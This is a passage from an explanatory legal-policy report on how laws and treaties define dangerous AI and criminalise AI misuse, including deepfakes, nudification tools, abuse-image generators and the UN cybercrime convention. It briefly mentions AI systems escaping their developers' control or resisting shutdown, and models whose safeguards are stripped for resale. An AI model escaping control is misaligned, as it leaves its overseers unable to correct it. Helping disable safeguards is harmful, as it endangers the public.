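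Most of the definitions exclude the fraud, despite its 20,000 victims, and cover the research, which has hurt nobody. This is reasonable for laws meant to prevent catastrophes, but it means that "dangerous AI" and AI misuse overlap only slightly, whereas most acts that fit a definition of terrorism are already serious crimes. The EU's research exclusion also has a weakness, because a model that can help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control can do so before anyone sells it.

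### Military and security exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors. Governments pressed for this exclusion early. ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, reported that a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency of the EU's Council already excluded military and national security systems. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework".

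The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence. Parties to the convention also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

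Negotiators of the draft terrorism convention have argued over the same choice. The coordinator's text exempted a military's activities if other international law governed them, while the OIC's version required the activities to be lawful. The EU's reasoning about armies resembles the coordinator's text, and the Council of Europe's security clause and California's wording are closer to the OIC's. If an intelligence agency used AI to track journalists illegally, the EU exclusion would still apply, because it depends on the system's purpose, not on whether the surveillance was lawful. Under the Council of Europe's clause, the journalists could at least argue that the agency had lost its exemption.

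Governments accepted these AI exemptions with much less trouble than the UN has had over terrorism, where states sympathized with different sides. The AI exemptions protect every government's own forces, and no bloc of states has demanded an exemption for liberation movements.

A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that the national security exception in the EU's AI Act is hard to reconcile with the case law of the EU's court, and that national security is difficult to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. If police use one face recognition system to find both spies and shoplifters, its purpose is not exclusively national security, so the act should apply. If an agency bought a separate system only to find spies, that system could fall outside the act.

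Miotti's draft has no such exemption and bans both "civilian or military" development. This is more consistent if the danger lies in the model itself, because a system that escapes control is no safer if a military developed it. The lack of an exemption also helps explain why governments have not taken up the idea. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would check each other's use of chips, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

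### How far the comparison with terrorism holds

States disagree about whose violence counts as terrorism, while disagreements about dangerous AI are mostly over which danger matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that states would have to agree on their reasons for a limit before they could tell when to relax it. Possible reasons range from human extinction and engineered pandemics to unemployment. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that the US government and AI companies risk concentrating on the worst weapons and missing likelier ways for terrorists to use AI. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten people and injured twenty would not meet California's definition unless it also caused a billion dollars in damage.

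Governments have used broad terrorism laws against protesters and critics, and some wording in AI definitions could be abused the same way. If a newspaper used a model to search leaked documents, a government might call the model a "national security" risk and rely on that phrase in Miotti's definition to ban it. The numerical thresholds make this harder, because a law that reaches only companies with very large models, and penalizes only those with revenue above $500 million, is of little use against a newspaper.

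The comparison with terrorism is weakest on lawful use. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to bomb a bus, whereas most people who use a model above any of these thresholds are doing ordinary work. A state gives up little by condemning terrorism in general, but it would give up a great deal by banning everything that fits a definition of dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo some of the technology's benefits. Companies would therefore have a strong interest in the definition. Finke expects them to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition was meant to achieve.

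Computing power is also easier to measure than a terrorist's purpose. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Lawmakers can revise the threshold as well:

- **EU:** the Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.
- **California:** from January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.
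- **Miotti's draft:** the members would meet at least once a year to review the ban threshold.

California's reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell, before training starts, that the law will apply. The principle of legality requires something similar of the definition of a crime. The UN's draft definition of terrorism, by comparison, has hardly changed since 2002, and there is no routine procedure for updating it.

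A fixed threshold for computing power is precise, but it gradually lets more capable models through because, as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Miotti's draft describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" that states are expected to lower. Finke writes that, among possible conditions for relaxing a limit, those that track the risk most accurately tend to be the hardest to verify.

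### Acting before anyone commits a crime

The best argument for a general definition is that it can cover a danger before anyone commits a listed act. States wrote most of the sectoral conventions in response to attacks. That approach was workable for hijackings, but an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, might do irreversible damage the first time.

Suppose a company's tests show that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Nobody has asked it for a weapon, so there is no offender, and a law against using AI to make weapons would not apply. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they test for such capabilities, what they do about them, and how they review those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Miotti's draft would go further by having states prepare to halt a training run before it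 crosses the ban threshold, or immediately after. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes control harder, because chips spread to more places and become harder to monitor. These arguments are much weaker for fraud, which happens often enough for lawmakers to adjust the law as cases arise.

The main objection is vagueness. Miotti's definition, which has the widest reach, is partly circular because it defines dangerous AI as AI that poses severe risks. The League of Nations' 1937 definition of terrorism had the same flaw. Miotti's test for human-level AI is "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of 2026 already meet it, and the defence could answer with a list of tasks at which they still do worse than most people. An engineer therefore could not tell, before starting a training run, whether it would be a crime.

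A computing threshold would solve the engineer's problem, but exceeding it would be a crime whether or not the model was dangerous. Criminal law sometimes works this way. A driver who speeds on an empty road breaks the law without endangering anyone, but the usual penalty is a fine. Long prison sentences would be hard to justify when the experts who propose the thresholds admit that they do not know at what level models become dangerous.

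Regulation can use vaguer wording than criminal law because regulators have time to work out the details. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a separate bill from the one that amended the RAISE Act, would require minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" and give a state office until July 2028 to write them. Companies would then have detailed rules to follow. If the same phrase defined a crime without such rules, defendants would learn what "unreasonable" meant only at trial.

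## Which acts of AI misuse are already crimes?

Using AI to steal money, break into computers or distribute images of child abuse is already a crime in most countries, usually under a law that does not mention AI. Some lawmakers have also made it a crime to create or share certain kinds of AI-made content. The UK has criminalized tools for producing such content, and Italy has raised sentences for ordinary crimes when the offender's use of AI made the crime harder to resist or more harmful. Each of these laws describes a particular act, so no court has to decide whether an AI system is dangerous in general.

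### Old offences that apply whatever the tool

In Florida, David Sanchez posed as the online streamer N3ON to convince the organizers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He opened accounts that appeared to be N3ON's, signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent a recording of an AI-made copy of the streamer's voice. The organizers transferred him about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. A federal judge sentenced Sanchez to 47 months for money laundering and aggravated identity theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

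The American law on aggravated identity theft applies to anyone who, while committing certain other felonies, "knowingly transfers, possesses, or uses, without lawful authority, a means of identification" of another person. Here the conduct is using the identification, the circumstances are the lack of authority and the accompanying felony, and the mental element is knowledge. Congress passed this law in 2004, long before voice cloning was common, but it applies however an impersonator produces the voice, so a human mimic who ran the same scheme could face the same charge. The offence adds a fixed two years to the sentence for the other felony, slightly more than half of what Sanchez received.

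Offences like this rarely complicate extradition, since fraud is a crime almost everywhere, but they can leave AI out by accident. Since 2015 it has been a crime in the UK to possess a guide to sexually abusing children, but the definition excluded guides to making "pseudo-photographs", which only look like photographs. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered a guide to generating such images with AI, which the old wording probably did not cover. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that the new act amends the definition to include AI-made images.

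Constitutional rights can also limit an existing offence. Federal prosecutors accuse a Wisconsin man of producing, distributing and possessing realistic AI-generated images of child abuse. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* explains that Supreme Court precedent protects possessing such images at home when they depict no particular child. One judge agreed but wrote that courts would benefit from new guidance because technology has advanced so far, as Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports. The defendant still faces the production and distribution charges, according to Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

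Three weeks after that ruling, a man in Utah received five years in prison for possessing digitally altered abuse images (US Department of Justice, *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment*, 2026). The ruling does not bind courts in Utah and would not have helped him if the images showed real children.

### New offences on AI-made content

A fake sexual image of an adult may not fit any old offence, because its maker has not secretly photographed, threatened or robbed anyone. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the offences that several countries have written to fill this gap. Four of them differ as follows when the victim is an adult:

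| Country | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating the image, or asking someone to create it | Intention to create or request it, without a reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| South Korea | Creating the image | Intention, even without a plan to share it | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching it | Intention | 3 years |
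| Australia (federal law) | Transmitting the image | Knowledge that the person does not consent, or recklessness about it | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also created or altered it |
| United States (federal law) | Publishing the image online | Knowing publication, with either intent to harm or actual harm | 2 years |

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls an AI-generated intimate image a "digital forgery" if it shows an identifiable person and a reasonable viewer would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The prosecutor has to prove that the accused knowingly published it through an online service without the person's consent. The image must not be a matter of public concern or show anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The publication must also have been intended to cause the person psychological, financial or reputational harm, or have actually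 caused it. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult to intimidate, extort or distress someone carries up to 18 months in prison.

The English offence in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* applies earlier, when the image is created, and requires no harm. A person commits it by intentionally creating an image that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, if the adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. The creator's motive is irrelevant, but anyone with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence. The government must review that defence within two years.

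A student in London who makes a realistic nude picture of an adult classmate and keeps it on his phone commits a crime under English law, and would also commit one in South Korea. Australian and American federal law would apply only if he sent or posted the picture, although some states in both countries also punish creation. An obvious cartoon would not be covered by the English creation offence or the American federal one, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

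These differences matter if he leaves the country. A state that punishes only sharing could refuse to extradite him for creating the picture. The short English sentence is another obstacle, because the UN's model extradition treaty covers only offences with a maximum of at least one or two years in prison, and the English offence carries a maximum of six months.

England also punishes requests for fake nudes, even if nobody makes the image and "regardless of where in the world" the person asked is located. Someone in Leeds who orders one from a foreign website therefore commits an offence. This helps the police pursue the customer when they cannot reach the supplier.

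Parliament passed the creation and request offences in 2025, but they took effect only on 6 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes their entry into force to the controversy over Grok, an AI tool on the social network X that people had used to make sexualized images. A law against sharing intimate images without consent had been in force since January 2024. Under it, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the sharer intended to cause distress, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *New intimate image abuse laws announced* (2024).

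A new offence can create doubt about what older laws cover. Since 2022, people in the United States have been able to sue in federal court over the sharing of real intimate images, but whether this right extends to forged images is unsettled. The National Association of Attorneys General warns in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* that courts may now decide it does not, because Congress wrote separate offences for real and forged images. The act that created these offences states that they do not limit other laws, which gives victims a reply to that argument.

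A bill introduced in Denmark in October 2026 takes a different approach and would protect people's faces and voices from imitation. Bailie calls this a novel use of copyright law to create personality rights, and notes that people still debate whether copyright is the right framework. The bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). A law that covers more than sexual images needs such an exception because a fake video of a prime minister may be meant as a joke or a protest rather than a fraud.

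### Tool offences

Under UK law it was already a crime to make, possess or distribute AI-generated images of child abuse, but there was no specific offence of owning a model tuned to produce them. The UK government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

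Parliament responded with a tool offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child abuse images. A separate section of the act deals with tools for making fake intimate images of adults, often called nudification apps. The two offences differ in several ways:

| | Child abuse image generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering |
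| Purpose of the tool | Made or adapted for creating abuse images | A reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for creating fake intimate images |
| Main defence | Someone who possessed or supplied it did not know what it was or have cause to suspect | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not yet: the official text gives no start date | 29 June 2026 |

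Because image models are dual use, the wording of the child abuse offence has to separate criminal suppliers from ordinary developers. The government states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. The text supports this, because a company that builds a model for illustrators has not made it for creating abuse images. If a customer later adapts the model for that purpose, the customer commits the offence.

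The nudification offence is harder for companies to avoid. The test is the view of a reasonable person who considers all the circumstances, so a supplier cannot escape simply by denying any bad purpose. A firm that advertises an art program but knows that most customers use it to undress strangers might have difficulty at trial. Consent is relevant only to the defence, so an app that lets couples make fake nudes of each other is covered unless its maker can prove that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using it on others.

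Both offences can apply to companies, and to managers who consented to the crime or connived at it. They also cover UK nationals and companies acting abroad. Internet service providers are exempt if they only carry the data, or if they unknowingly store a tool for a user and remove it promptly once they find out. A foreign company that runs its website from another country may avoid prosecution unless that country has a similar law.

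### Heavier sentences when an offender uses AI

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October of that year, adds the use of AI to the aggravating circumstances in the criminal code. This circumstance can apply to any crime, but only if the AI system was an "insidious means" of committing it, hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences worse. A judge can then raise the sentence by up to a third.

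Suppose a swindler phones a shopkeeper using a clone of her supplier's voice and asks her to pay an invoice into a new account. The heavier sentence should be available because the imitation defeats her usual check of recognizing the caller. It is less clear whether that sentence should apply to a swindler who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email. Correcting spelling is hardly insidious, but a prosecutor could argue that fluent Italian made a foreign gang's message believable.

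Without conditions like these, the rule would soon mean little, because once most people write with AI, it would increase the penalty for nearly every fraud. The catch-all clause in the model law for Latin America and the Caribbean takes a similar approach. Neither rule causes much difficulty over double criminality, because the underlying crime stays the same. But a heavier sentence does not help when the conduct is not yet a crime.

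The Italian law also creates a new offence of spreading images, videos or voices falsified with AI, punishable by one to five years in prison. It applies if the content is likely to deceive and the person depicted has not consented and suffers unjust harm. This offence is much broader than the four countries' sexual deepfake offences, since it also covers a fake recording of a politician or a business rival. The law also raises the penalties for market manipulation and for deceiving voters when the offender uses AI.

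### The EU's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a list of specific prohibitions enforced by fines instead of prison. Since 2 February 2025, companies and public bodies have not been allowed to sell or use AI for certain purposes, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
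- building face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage";
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the scraping ban, a regulator has to show that the system collected facial images indiscriminately and used them to create or expand a database. Some of the other bans are less precise. The manipulation ban, for instance, requires a judgment about whether the system "materially" distorted a person's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

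The list can also grow. The European Commission must consider once a year whether the list needs changes, and in 2026 lawmakers added the ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, less than two years after the act entered into force. States took four decades to extend the hijacking convention to hijackings by technological means. The EU has a permanent legislature that can amend its laws, while the members of a treaty have no shared legislature that can amend the treaty.

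The act does not regulate private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it can reach the company behind a nudification app but not a student who uses the app on a classmate. Criminal law has to cover the student's conduct. One EU directive requires member states to criminalize the non-consensual sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027, according to Bailie. In June 2026 the EU also agreed to criminalize AI-made child abuse material, grooming minors to produce such material, and paying to watch live-streamed abuse (AFP, *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content*, Digital Journal, 2026). Nobody can be convicted under either measure alone, because both work through directives that each member state must turn into national law.

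### What existing treaties already cover

The Council of Europe has concluded that no new treaty is needed to make AI-generated child abuse images a crime. In a joint statement in June 2026, the committees that oversee its Budapest Convention on cybercrime and its Lanzarote Convention on protecting children described the offences in both treaties as "technology-neutral", meaning that they cover creating, altering and distributing abuse material by any means, including AI. The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention, so this reading matters well beyond Europe.

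The 2001 Budapest Convention supports the committees' position. Its offence on child abuse material covers "realistic images" of a minor without specifying how the images are made. This content-based definition has lasted better than one based on technology would have.

However, the coverage is less complete than the joint statement might suggest. States that join the Budapest Convention may opt out of its provision on realistic images, and the Lanzarote Convention allows a similar exception for producing and possessing images of children who do not exist. The United States joined the Budapest Convention on the condition that it would apply the provision on realistic images only as far as its constitution permits. Given the appeals court's decision on possession at home, an American and a British court could reach opposite results about the same invented image, although both countries are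 parties to the Budapest Convention.

The statement also does not resolve the problem of tuned models, which led the UK to write a new law. The Budapest Convention's tool offence covers programs and passwords for hacking and similar attacks on computers, but not tools for making abuse images. A state could comply with the convention and still have no law against selling a model trained on pictures of a named victim.

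The committee on the Budapest Convention is also studying AI and cybercrime more broadly. In June it extended the working group's mandate to the end of October 2026 and asked for the final study at its next session, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026). The statement on child abuse material therefore leaves open whether existing treaties are adequate for other kinds of AI misuse.

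### Prosecutions and takedowns

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Cole reports that he harassed women with threats and fake sexual images, some of which showed the women with male relatives. He also posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

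Most of that prison sentence must be for older crimes. The indictment contained one charge of publishing digital forgeries alongside charges of cyberstalking and producing child abuse material, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*. The forgery offence carries at most two years when the victim is an adult, so the other offences account for at least 13. The new offence may matter more when an offender publishes fakes but does not stalk anyone or create images of children. Ohio had no deepfake law of its own, so federal law filled a gap there.

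Older offences can also lead to light sentences. A Manhattan judge decided that a year already spent in jail was enough for the Ukrainian developer behind OnlyFake, a website that used AI to fake identity documents, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the legal requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the requirement took effect in May 2026, Newsroom America reports. Victims can report platforms that miss the deadline through a dedicated website, described in the FTC's *How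 to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The letters and the reporting website are evidence that the agency is trying to enforce the law, but they do not show how many images platforms have removed.

Far more offences are probably committed than prosecuted. The UK government reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025, an increase of 26,385 percent on the year before, which implies about 13 videos in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but most of the people who made these videos have presumably not faced trial.

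### Whether agreement is easier on specific acts

Lawmakers have often agreed quickly on these offences. The US Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. California, New York and the EU have also adopted general definitions of dangerous AI, but have not used them to define crimes.

The subject probably explains much of this agreement. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim, and few people will defend publishing one without consent. Even fewer will defend child abuse images. The Danish exception for satire suggests that governments would find it harder to agree on political deepfakes, because they would have to decide which false or mocking statements about themselves to punish.

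Even a narrow offence can be badly drafted. Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024 over vague language and excessive criminal penalties, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The post criticizes Congress for then passing the bill with little debate despite free speech and due process objections. Cole notes that critics also fear people will abuse the 48-hour removal rule to censor lawful material.

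To write a common offence, states would still have to agree on whether creating an image without sharing it should be a crime, whether the offender must intend harm, and whether the maximum sentence should be six months or seven years. These differences are easier to negotiate than the dispute over who counts as a terrorist, because a treaty can require every member to punish sharing and leave the rest optional. The UN cybercrime convention already includes an offence on sharing intimate images.

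The criminal law covers tools that help with other serious crimes much less fully. The UK's new tool offences concern only sexual images. English law already makes it a crime to supply a program knowing that it was designed or adapted for fraud, so a model tuned to write scam messages should be covered. But none of the new AI offences described above would apply to someone who strips the safeguards from a model and sells it as a guide to making biological weapons. If the seller knew that a buyer was planning an attack, prosecutors could probably charge him as an accomplice. If he sold it to anyone who paid, without asking what they wanted it for, prosecutors would have to fit his conduct into weapons or terrorism laws that were written with human instructors in mind.

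## What does the UN cybercrime treaty show about adding AI offences one by one?

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lists eleven offences rather than defining cybercrime. None of them mentions AI, although several cover crimes that people commit with it. States kept the list short by dropping most of the security and speech offences that Russia wanted, but they agreed to share electronic evidence about a much wider range of crimes. In January 2027 they are due to start negotiating a protocol on further offences, and Russia and China have both proposed some on AI.

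### The eleven offences

Article 2 of the convention, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), defines 15 terms, from "traffic data" to "emergency", but not the word in the title. The offences are in articles 7 to 17. All of them require intention, and states may narrow most of them:

| Article | Offence | How a state may narrow it |
|---|---|---|
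| 7 | Accessing a computer system without right | Require a breach of security or a dishonest aim, for example |
| 8 | Intercepting private data transmissions | Require a dishonest or criminal aim, for example |
| 9 | Damaging, deleting or altering data | Require serious harm |
| 10 | Seriously hindering a computer system | No option |
| 11 | Misuse of devices | Opt out of most of the article |
| 12 | Forging electronic data | Require an intent to defraud or similar |
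| 13 | Theft or fraud through a computer system | No option |
| 14 | Child sexual abuse material | Limit it to real children or to visual material |
| 15 | Grooming a child for a sexual offence | Require a further act towards the offence |
| 16 | Sharing intimate images without consent | Require an intent to cause harm |
| 17 | Laundering the proceeds of crime | Exempt the person who committed the original crime, if basic principles of national law require it |

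A swindler who uses a cloned voice on an internet call to persuade a shopkeeper to send money has committed fraud under article 13, which covers deception through a computer system. Someone who uses AI to generate a passport image to pass a bank's identity check has probably committed forgery under article 12. The articles can cover these acts without mentioning AI because they describe what the offender does to the victim or the data.

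It is less certain that Article 16 covers sexual deepfakes. It defines an intimate image as a visual recording "made by any means", which could include a generated one. But the recording must also have been "private at the time of the recording", and a sexual deepfake does not record any private moment. A defence lawyer could argue that the article covers only real photographs and videos. Several countries have made sexual deepfakes a crime, so this doubt could affect real cases.

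Article 4 also links the convention to the sectoral treaties. A state that is party to another UN treaty creating offences must ensure that those offences are still crimes when committed through a computer system. A party to the terrorism financing convention, for instance, has to punish a donor who funds terrorism online. Under the same article, this does not make the older offences into offences under the cybercrime convention.

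### What states left out

Russia presented its first draft in 2016 at a forum held by its security service, the FSB, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Russia came to dislike the term "cybercrime" because it limited the treaty largely to hacking. By 2021 its draft was 69 pages long and treated much more conduct as cybercrime than existing treaties did, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's vision for a cybercrime treaty*.

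Meduza lists eleven kinds of offence from the 2021 draft that did not survive the negotiations:

- terrorism, extremism, incitement to subversive or armed activity, and arms trafficking;
- rehabilitating Nazism or justifying genocide, and using digital information to mislead people;
- driving someone to suicide, and drawing minors into dangerous unlawful acts;
- selling drugs, distributing counterfeit medicines, and infringing copyright.

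Each of these offences was separate, so states could drop them and still adopt a treaty. Negotiators of the draft comprehensive convention on terrorism have not had that option, because a dispute over whom to exempt from its single definition holds up the entire text.

Some of the rejected offences are much vaguer than others. Arms and drug trafficking are fairly well defined and have their own treaties, so states could leave them out without creating much of a gap. "Extremism" and "subversive activity" have no settled meaning. CCDCOE's *Proposal of United Nations Convention*, a comment on the draft from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, warned that such offences could cover political statements.

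### Misuse of devices

Article 11 is a tool offence, and it comes closer than anything else on the list to a rule on AI models. The prosecutor must prove that the accused obtained, made, sold, distributed or possessed a covered item without any right to do so, and intended that someone use it for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. The covered items are passwords and similar access data, and devices or programs "designed or adapted primarily" for those crimes. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone carried out an attack.

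Negotiators took most of this wording from article 6 of the Budapest Convention, as a comparison in the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* shows. They added "obtaining" to the list of conduct and left out a sentence that lets Budapest members criminalise possession only when someone has several such items.

Suppose a man retrains an open language model on attack code and sells it to people he knows plan to break into hospital networks. He has committed the offence, because he adapted the program primarily for hacking and intends his customers to use it that way. The company that released the original model has not committed it, even if it expects some users to misuse the model, because it designed the model for general programming and does not intend the attacks.

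A security firm might build a very similar model to break into its clients' networks and report the weaknesses. Article 11 protects the firm by excluding cases where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a computer system. This exclusion adds little to the requirement of intent, but it gives the firm clear wording to cite if a prosecutor looks only at what the program can do.

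Independent researchers are in a weaker position. One who uses the same model to probe a bank's website without permission may intend to warn the bank, but the testing is not authorized and the access itself may be a crime under article 7. Meduza reports that human rights organizations warned during the negotiations that governments could use the treaty against security researchers, as well as dissidents and journalists.

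Article 11 covers only tools for the crimes in articles 7 to 10. It does not apply to a model tuned to write scam messages or to produce child abuse images, although a seller who helps a particular customer commit such a crime could be an accomplice under article 19. A protocol could extend article 11 to more crimes without defining AI, because its phrase "a device, including a program" already covers a model.

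### Evidence for crimes outside the list

The convention's rules on evidence apply to far more than the eleven offences. Under article 23, each member must give its investigators certain powers and use them to collect electronic evidence of "any criminal offence", including one that involved no hacking, such as a murder planned by text message. The powers include ordering a company to preserve specific data for up to 90 days, searching computers, and recording in real time who communicates with whom. Only the interception of content, such as the words of a call, is limited to serious offences, which each state chooses for itself.

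Under the convention, members share evidence on the listed offences and also on any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. According to Meduza, an investigator can ask another country for help if both countries treat the act as a serious crime. Walker and Oliveira (2024) write in *The final call* that collecting and sharing electronic evidence "drove the negotiations" and that many countries got the wide scope they wanted.

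The four-year test would divide the national AI offences in an odd way:

| National offence | Maximum sentence | "Serious crime" |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a sexual deepfake (South Korea) | 7 years | Yes |
| Spreading a harmful deepfake of any kind (Italy) | 5 years | Yes |
| Supplying a generator of child abuse images (UK, not yet in force) | 5 years | Yes |
| Supplying a nudification tool (UK) | 3 years | No |
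| Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult (US federal law) | 2 years | No |
| Creating a sexual deepfake (England and Wales) | 6 months | No |

South Korean police investigating the creation of a deepfake could meet the sentence test at home, but not if the evidence were held in England, where the same act carries only six months in prison. If article 16 covers deepfakes, sharing one would be a listed offence, so police investigating it could use the treaty whatever the sentence.

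The test measures how severely a state punishes an act, not how harmful the act is. A law that punishes "extremism" with five years in prison meets it as easily as a law against kidnapping, and a government whose maximum sentence is three years can raise that maximum. Two states with similar extremism laws could therefore use the convention to exchange evidence about a blogger who posted an AI-made satire of a president, even though negotiators refused to put extremism on the list. Leaving a vague offence off the list still has some effect, because the convention's rules on seizing and confiscating the proceeds of crime apply only to listed offences.

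### Objections and replies on human rights

The convention contains more safeguards than most of the sectoral treaties. Article 6 rules out interpreting the convention as permission to suppress freedoms such as expression and assembly. Article 24 makes the investigative powers subject to human rights law and proportionality. Article 40, like the bombings convention, lets a state refuse legal assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to persecute someone, for example for their political opinions. Iran, with Russia's support, called votes to delete part of article 6 and all of article 24. More than 100 countries voted against each deletion. An attempt to remove article 40's ground for refusal also failed.

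Critics reply that the safeguards leave much of the cooperation uncovered. According to *Joint letter to EU and member states on UN Cybercrime Convention*, published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, article 24 applies to international requests only as far as a state uses the investigative powers in that chapter to answer them. The safeguards therefore apply if the police must search a server to answer a foreign request, but may not apply if they already have the blogger's messages from an earlier case and simply pass them on. The refusal clause releases the government that receives a request from any duty to help, but it does not forbid a friendly government to hand over the data.

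States that wanted wide cooperation thought the text was protective enough. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Consultation*, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Cuba argued at a negotiating session in February 2024 that the draft already contained adequate safeguards, particularly in its articles on human rights and on limits to investigative powers. They thought further clauses would be redundant and could make the convention harder to carry out. The European Commission recommended that the EU join, according to the Council of the EU document on joining. It said the convention would create a basis for cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members, while respecting EU law and values.

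The Commission's argument is persuasive for crimes such as fraud and child abuse, where the evidence is often abroad and few governments want to protect the offender. It also depends on someone in the receiving country examining the request. A blogger whose data is in Germany can expect a court to apply the safeguards, but they offer little protection when the data is in a country that has the same extremism law as the requesting state and no independent judges.

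### Members and opt-outs

By 18 November 2026, 96 states and regional organizations had signed the convention, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it, according to *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The United States has not signed it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Russia plans to ratify with reservations, partly because it objects to the convention's title.

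The first three ratifications show how states can drop or narrow the offences on a treaty's list. Qatar declared that it is not bound by articles 14 to 16, on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they conflict with Islamic law, its legislation and its social values. Qatar may well punish sexual offences against children under its own law, but it has accepted no duty under this treaty to make them crimes. Azerbaijan will treat damage to data and most misuse of devices as crimes only if they cause serious harm. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists no objections from other states.

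Opt-outs like these keep a dispute over one offence from blocking the rest. They also weaken the list, since two members may have only some of the offences in common. All three states also opted out of the clause on settling disputes at the International Court of Justice, where Belgium had sued Senegal over its failure to try Hissène Habré.

The cybercrime convention also does less than the hijacking convention to deny suspects a safe haven. Under article 22, a state must give its courts authority over a suspect found on its territory only if it refuses extradition solely because the person is its citizen, and in other cases it can choose whether to do so. If a foreign hacker flees to a member state that refuses to extradite him for some other reason, its courts may have no power to try him for what he did abroad. A hijacker who fled to any member of the hijacking convention and was not extradited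 could be prosecuted there.

### The mandate for a protocol

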